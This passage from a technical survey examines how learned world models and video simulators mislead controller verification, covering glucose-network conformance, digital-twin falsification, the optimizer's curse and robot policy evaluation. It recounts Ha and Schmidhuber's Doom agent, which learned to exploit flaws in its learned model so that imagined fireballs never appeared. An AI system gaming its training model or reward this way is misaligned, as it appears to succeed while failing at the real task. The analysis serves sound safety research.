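Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a similar test with a learned model. The team fine-tuned a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show as the robot moved. They used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table and then ran the robot's control program in the generated video.

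The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This shows that a learned video model can reveal real failures, but the paper gives only examples and no transfer rate to compare with Fremont and colleagues' figures.

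The team's ordinary tests suggest that some of the predicted failures were spurious. They compared eight versions of the control program in 80 matched combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved on the same combinations, so some attempts that failed in the video must have succeeded in reality. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

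Even when a task fails both in the model and on the robot, the reasons may differ. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run the robot grasps the cloth and drops it, but in the learned model it tries to grasp the basket. A comparison that records only success or failure would count this as agreement. An engineer who relied on the model would work on how the robot chooses its target instead of fixing its grip.

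Zhang and colleagues tested seven learned world models for such mismatches. In one set of two-armed tasks, they compared how often planning and execution failures occurred in the learned models and in a conventional simulator. The models' failure rates differed from the simulator's by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What a spurious failure can cost

Checking every predicted failure on the plant can use up the testing budget. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing tests better. The method fits a predictor to the few results from the target system, then corrects it with results from a cheaper proxy, such as a simulator. The correction is larger where the proxy's results correlate more closely with the predicted target results in similar scenarios.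 The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested. In driving, manipulation and walking-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many target failures as the methods it was compared with. Some of the targets were simulators, so this is only partly evidence about physical testing.

An unchecked spurious failure can lead an engineer to discard a working controller. A worse result is possible if the engineer adjusts the controller until the failure disappears from the model, because the adjusted controller can be unsafe. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + u and the controller is u = −0.15x. As before, the loop starts with |x| ≤ 1, and |x| must never exceed 1.5. With this controller, the plant follows x⁺ = 0.95x and is safe.

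Suppose the learned model is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, so it predicts only a tenth of the action's true effect. With the same controller, the model gives x⁺ = 1.085x, and a run from x = 1 passes 1.5 at step 5. The engineer responds to this spurious failure by strengthening the controller to u = −2.5x. The model then gives x⁺ = 0.85x, which a sound verifier can prove safe. But the plant follows x⁺ = −1.4x. From x = 1 it moves to −1.4 and then to 1.96, which breaks the specification at step 2.

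Running the original controller on the plant for one step would have exposed the error, because the state would have fallen to 0.95 when the model predicted a rise to 1.085. Without that check, the engineer has replaced a safe controller with one that is unsafe on the plant, despite a correct proof that it is safe on the model.

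## A glucose model that is accurate and wrong about insulin

A learned model can predict well on held-out data and still get the direction of an action's effect wrong, not just its size. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, found this in two of the three networks they trained to predict blood glucose.

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump. They try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High glucose damages organs over the years, while very low glucose can cause coma or death. An *artificial pancreas* consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that chooses the doses, usually by using a model to predict glucose. Commercial versions can deliver insulin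 but cannot remove it, so after an overdose the patient has to eat or drink sugar.

Each network received seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, taken every five minutes over the past half hour, and predicted glucose 60 minutes ahead. The plain design had two layers of eight units. The split design processed insulin separately in its first layer, imitating physiologists' models, which first calculate how much insulin is still active. The sign-constrained design was a split network with limits on its weights.

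The data came from a clinical trial in which people wore sensors at home for an average of 37.8 days. Kushner and colleagues give the number of people as 24 and then, two sentences later, as 29. The right number is almost certainly 24. The trial's own report, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Insulin Informed Advisory System with Automated Titration* (2018), gives that number, as does *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Kushner, Breton and Sankaranarayanan, which also gives the same average duration.

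| Model | Test error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Split | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| Sign-constrained | 46 | 61% | No |
| "Glucose will stay as it is" | 56 | 58% | No |

The test error is a root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the prediction errors and gives large ones extra weight. The three networks are so close on both accuracy measures that an engineer would have no reason to prefer the sign-constrained one.

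### Checking the direction of insulin's effect

Physiologists know that, all else being equal, more insulin means lower glucose. Kushner and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it obeys this law, and they checked each network as follows:

1. Make two copies of the network with identical weights.
2. Give both copies the same seven glucose readings and the same doses, except at one of the seven times. There the first copy receives a dose I and the second receives I + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.1 unit.
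3. Subtract the first copy's prediction from the second's, and call the difference z.
4. Find the largest value that z can take over all permitted inputs.

If the largest z is zero or less, an extra 0.1 unit at that time never raises the prediction. The same is true of larger increases, because each is a series of small ones. Kushner and colleagues found the largest z with mixed-integer optimisation, which Sherlock also uses in its global search. Two copies of the plain network have 32 hidden units, which is a small problem for a modern solver.

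The permitted glucose readings ranged from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and consecutive readings could differ by at most 25 mg/dL. The dose under test could be up to 5 units, and each of the other doses up to 0.1 units.

The plain and split networks both failed. In the split network, an extra 0.1 unit of insulin given 15 minutes before the prediction could raise predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The sign-constrained network passed at all seven time points.

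The solver's first counterexample contained glucose readings that jumped between 176 and 151, which real patients seldom show. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the check on 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial and let the solver choose only the doses. The worst violations were almost as large as before. This is one of them, in the split network:

| Minutes before the prediction | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Predicted glucose in an hour |
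|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

Physiology already implies that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, so nobody has to replay this counterexample on a patient. The drop from 72 to 43 in five minutes is steeper than the original check allowed, so it may be a sensor error. If so, a controller would still receive the faulty reading and have to act on it.

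### Why training produced the wrong direction

People with diabetes usually take a large dose of insulin, called a *bolus*, just before a meal. The meal soon raises their glucose, while the insulin takes one to two hours to lower it. The networks received data on the doses but not the meals, so they could learn to associate a dose with the rise in glucose that followed it. This is an example of *confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor (the meal) influences both the action (the dose) and the outcome (the glucose level).

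Kushner and colleagues had removed sequences in which a meal fell between the last input and the predicted reading. This would not remove the effect of unlogged meals or meals eaten during the half hour of inputs. They did not test their explanation by retraining the networks with meals as an input, but their multi-hour study gives it some support. In that study, adding the carbohydrate eaten in the past hour as an input reduced the error for people who had just eaten from 31 to 27 mg/dL, while the error for everyone else stayed at 24. The lack of meal data was therefore distorting the predictions, although this comparison measures accuracy and not the direction of insulin's effect.

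The counterexample suggests another confounder. Even without the extra insulin, the network predicts a rise from 43 to 181 mg/dL, which would be strange unless the person ate something. People with low glucose generally take sugar, so records of low glucose largely show people recovering. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan had discarded whole nights from an earlier data set when patients needed sugar to treat a low.

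The data were also uneven. About 98 percent of the insulin values were *basal*, meaning small background doses of less than 0.1 unit. Only 6 percent of the glucose values were low, while 44 percent were normal and 48 percent were high. When Kushner and colleagues repeated the check within each range, the violations were smallest for high glucose and much larger for normal and low glucose, where extra insulin is most dangerous. They suggest this is partly because people with high glucose often take a correcting dose without eating. Their glucose then falls, so these records show insulin's true effect.

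More records of the same kind would probably not correct the error, since they would reflect the same habits. Checking that inputs lie within the range of the training data would not detect it either, because the violations occurred at ordinary doses. Raising the dose limit to 10 units, well beyond the training data, did not make the worst cases worse.

### A safety proof in the wrong model

If a controller gives insulin when glucose is low, a verifier could prove it safe in a model with this error. Suppose each step lasts an hour, G is glucose in mg/dL and u is the dose in units. The learned model is G⁺ = G + 50u, while the patient follows G⁺ = G − 50u. The controller aims for 100, so below 100 it gives

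u = (100 − G)/50

and otherwise it gives nothing. The specification is that glucose starting between 70 and 100 never falls below 70.

In the model, the dose always brings glucose to exactly 100 in one step and keeps it there, so a sound verifier can prove the loop safe. In the patient, the same controller gives G⁺ = 2G − 100, which doubles the distance from 100 every hour. From 90, glucose falls to 80, then 60, then 20. After each fall the controller gives more insulin, because in its model insulin raises glucose.

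This example is exaggerated, since real insulin acts over several hours and the networks responded wrongly only to some inputs. But many controllers choose doses by searching for the best predicted outcome. If the model predicts that insulin will raise low glucose, such a controller can choose extra insulin to raise it.

Testing the controller on another learned model may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, Dutta and colleagues used one network to choose the insulin doses and another, trained on the same data, to simulate the patient. Two networks trained on confounded data could share an error, and the simulated patient would then recover after a harmful dose. Their data were less exposed to confounding than the trial data because they were recorded at night, and the group dropped the first three hours of each night to reduce the influence of dinner.

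### Building the direction into the network

The law holds in the sign-constrained network because every weight from an insulin input into the first layer is zero or negative, and every weight in the later layers is zero or positive. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs max(0, 2 − 4I), where I is an insulin input, and the next weight is 30. The unit adds 48 to the prediction when I is 0.1, 36 when I is 0.2, and nothing when I is 0.5 or more. More insulin can never raise this contribution, and the same is true of every path from an insulin input to the output.

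During training, the program resets any weight with the wrong sign to zero. The resulting guarantee holds for all inputs, including those outside the region the solver searched. This constraint barely reduced accuracy, so leaving it out is hard to justify.

Any model that breaks the law is wrong about the plant, but so are some that obey it. The rule "glucose will stay as it is" obeys the law because it ignores insulin. The sign constraints may push a network partway towards ignoring insulin too, because where confounded data imply that insulin raises glucose, the closest prediction the constraints allow is that it has no effect. Kushner and colleagues found that the sign-constrained network responded less strongly to insulin than the other two, but they did not establish which response was the right size for the patients.

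Underestimating insulin's effect can be dangerous too. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but the model predicts 25. To bring glucose from 200 to 120, a controller using the model gives 3.2 units, and the patient's glucose falls by 160, to 40. The model correctly predicts that insulin lowers glucose, so it would pass the check, but a proof that this controller avoids low glucose in the model would give false assurance about the patient.

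### What records of past treatment can establish

Kushner and colleagues could recognise the error because physiologists already knew what insulin does. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) explain why records alone are not enough to learn an action's effect when nobody knows it in advance. A *digital twin* is a simulation model meant to predict how a real process will respond to actions. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for essentially every starting condition and every sequence of actions, it predicts the distribution of outcomes that would occur if someone imposed those actions.

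If the people in the records sometimes departed from a given sequence of actions, even infinitely many records do not determine what that sequence would do to everyone. This is a standard theorem of causal inference. The records contain the sequence's outcome only for the people who received it, and those people may differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded.

For example, suppose everyone who takes a certain dose also eats a meal, nobody else eats, and the records omit meals. Glucose rises by 40 mg/dL in those who took the dose and stays level in the others. Two explanations fit equally well:

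| Effect of the dose | Effect of the meal | Change in the records | Change if someone takes the dose without eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| −20 | +60 | +40 | −20 |

A network trained on these records could predict them perfectly and still get the last column wrong. That is the column a controller needs, because a controller changes when people receive insulin.

Records are enough in principle if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that whoever chose the actions used only recorded information and perhaps an independent coin toss. A randomised trial ensures this. Cornish and colleagues prove that it also holds if the recorded history and the action fully determine the next observation, which may be a reasonable assumption for some machines and is true of the scalar plants in the earlier examples. Records of human driving are less likely to meet the condition, because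 drivers brake for hazards that the log may omit, and some learned driving models do follow commanded actions poorly.

Without such an assumption, records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose that 80 percent of a group of patients received a treatment, that the treated patients' glucose then averaged 150, and that glucose in this group always lies between 100 and 200. If everyone had received the treatment, the group's average would have been between 140 (0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100) and 160 (0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 200). A twin that predicts 170 is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing the treatment, while one that predicts 155 passes but may still be wrong. If only 10 percent had received the treatment, the limits would be 105 and 195, and the test would reject few predictions.

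Cornish and colleagues extended this method to sequences of treatments and used it on Pulse, a simulator of human physiology built from equations. They compared Pulse with data from the first four hours of intensive care for about 11,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each about the average of one quantity after a particular series of treatments. The hypotheses they rejected covered ten quantities and included 5 of the 96 about glucose, which Pulse overestimated. Overestimating glucose makes a simulator optimistic if the danger is that glucose will fall too low.

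Comparing the twin's output directly with the records would have been misleading. The test rejected Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate in one case but not in another, even though the rejected predictions were closer to the recorded averages.

### Twins that matched 394 people

Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) put much more physiology into their networks in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*. They trained ten small networks, one for each quantity in a model of the body, such as insulin in the blood or glucose in the tissues. Each network receives only the inputs used in the model's equation for that quantity. They trained the networks on 323,400 simulated days, with every meal known and with some doses too large, too small or late. Using simulated data largely removes the confounding from unrecorded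 meals, but makes the networks depend on the simulator's equations.

The group applied the two-copy check to each of the ten networks. Two passed completely, and the other eight violated the expected directions by tiny amounts, at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose. To turn this shared model into a twin of one person, they added another network that corrects the rate at which glucose changes, and trained it on two weeks of that person's records, including heart rate and sleep.

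The published checks cover only the shared networks. If more active insulin lowers the shared network's output by 2 but raises the personal network's by 3, it will make the twin's glucose rise faster. The personal network was trained on data from people's real habits, and meal records remained a weak point. Of the 44,133 meals people reported, only 11,205 kept their original size and time after the group compared them with insulin doses and the output of a meal-detection program.

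The group then simulated five-hour periods from later in the study for 394 people and compared the averages:

| | Real | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 147.2 | 149.2 |

All four differences were within margins the group had set in advance, such as one percentage point for time below 70. Each of the equation-based twins they tested for comparison missed at least one margin. These results are good evidence that the new twins reproduce a population's average glucose under its usual treatment.

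Agreement on averages is weaker evidence about individual predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An hour ahead, the twins' typical error was still 41 mg/dL. The twins were also too optimistic in some important situations, where they underestimated how often glucose was low. In periods with meals, real people spent 3.4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL and the twins 1.9 percent. In periods with physical activity, the figures were 3.8 and 2.7 percent. Both differences were outside the margin.

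The comparison also does not test what would happen under different treatment, because the twins received the same doses that people had taken. The group did simulate three meal sizes with three insulin doses each. The twins' median glucose moved in the expected directions, but there were no real outcomes to compare the simulations with. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues expect the twins to be accurate enough to help choose treatments, but write that this "will need to be tested in future research". A direct test would assign some doses at random, within limits that doctors consider safe, and compare each person's glucose with the twin's prediction.

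## Controllers judged by the model they were trained in

A glucose model's errors can cancel out when averaged over a population, but they stop cancelling when a program uses the model to choose doses. The program picks the dose with the best predicted outcome, and a dose can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its benefit.

Suppose an engineer has 100 controllers, each of which would succeed in 60 percent of attempts on the plant. The engineer scores them in a learned model, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points. The average score will be close to 60 percent. But the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5σ on average, so the top-scoring controller will score about 72.5 percent, which is 12.5 points too high. The average overestimate for the top-scoring controller would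 be about 1.5σ with 10 controllers, 3.2σ with 1,000, and 4.9σ with a million.

Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods for learning by trial and error, gives it as an inequality:

E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ]

Here Xₐ is the noisy score of option a, and E means the average over the noise. The highest score is, on average, at least as high as the highest average score of any single option.

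The search can still be worthwhile if the controllers differ in true performance. If that performance varies as much as the model's errors do, the top-scoring controller is on average about 1.8σ better than a typical one, and the model overestimates its performance by about the same amount.

Training usually searches much harder than this. It changes a controller's weights in whatever direction raises the predicted reward, so it can steer the controller towards states where the model's predictions are too favourable. These are often states for which the model had little training data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that a planner may do best by optimising only partway against a learned model.

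A formal proof about the same model does not correct for this selection. Dutta and colleagues used the same plant network F for both training and the proof, so the proof would have relied on any error in F that the controller had learned to exploit.

The same thing can happen when an engineer generates many controllers and keeps those that a verifier proves safe in the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are safe on the plant. All 100 are also safe in the model, but so are 5 percent of the other 900, which adds 45 unsafe controllers. A sound verifier that settles every case then proves 145 controllers safe in the model, and 31 percent of them are unsafe on the plant. If the task is harder and only 10 candidates are safe on the plant, the verifier proves about 60 controllers safe in a model with the same error rate, and about 83 percent of them are unsafe on the plant.

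### An agent that stopped the monsters from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a shooting game, a version of *Doom* for AI research. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The training data were 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 weights then played inside the second network's predictions, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the weights that gave the longest predicted survival.

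In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the imagined monsters from firing any fireballs. It could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. These tricks do not work in the real game. The predicting network had only learned an approximation of the game from random play, and the controller could also read that network's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen.

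The remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The predicting network outputs several possible next images with a probability for each, and the program picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, changes the odds, typically by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If "no fireball" has probability 0.8 and "fireball" 0.2, the odds against a fireball are 4 to 1. They become 4¹⁰ (about a million) to 1 at τ = 0.1 and 3.3 to 1 at τ = 1.15.

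Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller could get a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, and it did no better than random play in the real game. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared more often and moved less predictably. Tricks that relied on the network's exact response became unreliable, but dodging still worked, so the search was more likely to find it. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real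 game. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less.

Someone who saw only the imagined scores would have chosen the controller trained at a temperature of 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting because they could test the controllers in the real game. Randomness made the model harder to exploit, but choosing the right amount required data about the plant.

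Researchers have since tried other remedies. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists short imagined runs, groups of models whose disagreement signals uncertainty, and deliberately cautious training objectives. *WoVR* (2026) starts a robot's imagined runs from frames close to the decisive moments of a task, so that fewer prediction errors build up before the robot touches anything.

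### Robots tested in generated video

Roboticists call a controller a *policy*, and they increasingly test policies in learned video models because real tests are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

A test in a video model starts from a real camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". The policy chooses an action, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next action from those images. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) decides whether the robot succeeded.

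In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested a policy called OpenVLA this way. They compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator, so the "true" rates below are also simulated. They then added random noise to the policy's actions to see how the video model handled unfamiliar behaviour.

| Policy and tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in the video model |
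|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| With a little noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The success rates in the video model were too low for the original policy, whose runs were part of the model's training data, and too high for the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the rates still ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and the three noise levels too. However, the ranking is wrong when the two sets of results are combined. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeded in about 67 percent of runs in the simulator and 42 percent in the video model. The version with a little noise succeeded in 9 percent in the simulator and 50 percent in the video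 model. The uncertainty is large enough that the noisy version's rate in the video model may not really be higher than the original policy's, but the video model did not reproduce the simulator's drop from 67 percent to 9.

The published version of this work, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It found that policies' success rates in a video model were highly correlated with their success rates on real robots, and that the policies ranked in the same order in both.

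Optimism about failing policies has turned up in other video models. In one case in *MiraBench* (2026), the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the video showed a clean lift with no visible flaw. The likely reason is that the training videos mostly showed successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the size of the effect for four policies on three two-armed tasks, again with a simulator as the reference. For the baseline video model, the best-fitting line was

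predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would get a prediction of 91 percent, one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would get 18 percent, and one that never succeeds would get about 9 percent. After further training on how different actions change the outcome, the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points.

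### Correct rankings and wrong failure rates

An engineer choosing between two policies only needs to know which is better, but a safety claim usually needs the failure rate itself. Suppose three policies cause a collision in 1, 2 and 4 percent of real runs, and a model predicts 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 percent. The model ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between predicted and real rates is exactly 1, but collisions are 100 times as common as predicted.

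Researchers mostly report measures of ranking and correlation. Google DeepMind's robot team used one called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90, 60 and 50 percent, and the model predicts 60, 30 and 35 percent. The model has swapped the last two, so the violations are 0, 10 and 10 percentage points, and the average is 6.7.

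The team's video model also correctly predicted which changes to a scene would harm one policy most: unfamiliar objects, then a new background, then extra toys on the table. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real rates, but they were again too low. Other video models tend to overestimate success, so an engineer can't apply one standard correction to all video models.

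More recent studies report even higher correlations, though their tests differ in difficulty. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 real sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. Its video model received each policy's sequence of actions instead of running the policy in a loop, so an error in the video could not change the policy's next action. *ProWorld* (2026) ran three policies in a loop with its video model on four tasks and found a correlation of 0.95. It trained the model on failed attempts as well as successes, which reduced the number of imagined successes. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real trials per policy. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some of the disagreement may come from the real tests.

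The program that scores the video can add errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its vision-language model tended to score more leniently than people did, and in some runs it awarded success or near-success when the scene had barely changed. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes a majority vote of five judgments, which reduces random variation but not a leniency that all five share. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which follows WorldGym's released code, the scorer receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each run. Those frames may be enough to tell whether the carrot is on the plate, but they would not show a robot hitting someone's hand at frame 30.

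### Five levels of evidence for a world model

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as a reversal of trust. In conventional testing, engineers build a simulator from known physics, check it against measurements, and then use it to test a policy they do not yet trust. A video world model is itself learned and untested, so engineers have to validate it before its results count as evidence about the policy.

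They identify an *action-coverage gap* as one reason a model can mislead. A driving model learns from records of human driving, which contain few examples of actions that drivers seldom take. Even if the records are free of confounding, the model has little data from which to learn the outcomes of those actions. The policy under test may take them often. Suppose drivers brake hard in one recorded moment in 10,000. A model that is wrong about every such moment can still have excellent average accuracy, but a policy that brakes hard in one moment in 20 will encounter the error 500 times as often as it occurs in the records.

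Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, each of which requires the ones below it:

| Level | What the model's user may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Only that the video looks plausible | Measures of visual quality |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to suitably different videos | Tests of whether the video follows commanded actions |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time | A declared range of training conditions, a limit on drift, and a detector that rejects inputs outside the range |
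| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at or beyond the edge of the range can be traced to the model or the policy | Known signs of such failures and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, good results in the model predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between results in the model and in reality |

The ladder gives developers a clear list of what to show, but L4 needs strengthening for safety claims. As the collision example shows, the correlation can be perfect even when the predicted failure rates are 100 times too low, so a claim about how often a policy fails also requires checking the rates. Oefinger and colleagues also call the gap between a generative model and reality immeasurable, because no recording exists of the futures it generates. This seems too strong, since Google DeepMind's team rebuilt some generated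 scenes with real objects and ran the robot in them.

The group applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. For each clip, they commanded a manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used another network to infer the car's motion from the generated video.

| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
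| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic, but Epona followed the commands better. Both scored above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight manoeuvres. At 50 kilometres an hour, Epona stays within the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of a lane, for about 44 metres of road. Testing whether a policy handles a junction safely could easily require a longer stretch.

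Two models are too few to show how often image realism and accuracy in following commands diverge, and these two also differ in design, size and training data. The comparison used the commanded path rather than the path a real car would take, so the evidence for L2 is incomplete for both models. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study of seven video models on robot tasks. A model's usefulness as a test depended more on how faithfully it followed actions over long runs than on how realistic its images looked over short ones.

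### When a result from the model is useful

Training inside a learned model can produce controllers that work better on real robots. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a policy trained in a video model that had been corrected with real data succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the starting policy, averaged over four tasks on a two-armed robot. Training in the uncorrected model gave a gain of 8 points. These gains are convincing because they were measured on the robot and don't depend on the model's own scores being right. Similarly, the winner of the 100 controllers can be a good choice even if its score is inflated.

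A model that always predicts failure is never optimistic, so making a model more pessimistic is not enough to make it useful for judging controllers. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on a policy's recent failures reduced optimism by 12.4 points but also lowered the model's ratings of actions that worked. The paper's preferred method separated good actions from bad ones better, but choosing the highest-rated of several candidate actions brought no statistically clear benefit.

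A second learned model used to score the finished controller may share the first model's errors, as the two glucose networks could. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, say that the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system under test and covers the conditions that system will meet. Training the second model on separate data does not guarantee that independence. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that false gains can still appear when the data are separate, even if they come from a randomised trial.

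Suppose a robot's success rises with grip force up to a point, then falls because the robot crushes the object. An engineer has records of only light and medium grips, splits them into two halves, and fits a straight line to each half. Both lines slope upwards, so a policy that chooses the strongest grip based on the first line will also score highly on the second. Splitting the data removes errors that arise by chance in one half, but not errors caused by fitting a straight line or by lacking records of strong grips.

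A model that scored earlier policies accurately may not do so for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video. A policy trained inside the model is especially likely to do both. For an engineer to rely on the model's score for such a policy, the comparison with reality has to include policies trained the same way.

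The most direct evidence comes from running the finished controller on the plant, in conditions like those it will face, and counting every run. In the example of the 100 controllers, new runs of the winner would succeed 60 percent of the time on average, because the model's errors don't affect them. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The engineer can use the model to help choose which controllers to test and which situations to try first. If the engineer uses the results to retrain the controller, the new version needs new runs.

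## Bounding the model's error, from equations or from measurements

Test runs of a finished controller are evidence only about the conditions tested. An error bound can support a broader claim, because it extends a proof about the learned model to every system close enough to the model. Suppose the plant's next state never differs from the model's prediction by more than δ. The plant then follows the model's equation with an unknown extra term w, called a *disturbance*, whose size is at most δ. A verifier can check that the loop is safe for every sequence of disturbances within this bound.

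In the scalar example, the model and its controller become

x⁺ = 0.95x + w, with |w| ≤ δ

From x = 1, the worst case is 0.95 + δ, so the loop is certain to stay within |x| ≤ 1 only if δ ≤ 0.05. The bound has to hold only for |x| ≤ 1, because the loop never leaves that region. Here is how the argument works for three possible plants:

| Plant coefficient | Largest error for \|x\| ≤ 1 | Does the proof succeed? | Is the plant safe? |
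|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.10 | No | No |
| 1.13 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | No | Yes |

The proof now correctly fails for the plant with coefficient 1.2. It also fails for the safe plant with coefficient 1.0, because δ does not reflect the direction of the error.

An engineer who needs only the original limit of 1.5 can accept a δ of up to 0.075, since 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.075 = 1.5. But δ must then bound the model's error for all |x| ≤ 1.5, where this model's errors are larger.

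### How errors build up over time

Whether small errors build up depends on how strongly the model's closed loop reacts to a change in its state. A *Lipschitz constant* of a function is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Suppose the plant and the model start in the same state and then drift apart. At each step,

new gap ≤ L × old gap + δ

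where L is a Lipschitz constant of the model's closed loop. The term δ covers the model's error at the plant's current state. The term L × old gap covers the difference between the model's predictions from the two states. After k steps the gap is at most

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With L = 0.95 this never exceeds 20δ. With L = 1.2 it reaches 187δ after 20 steps.

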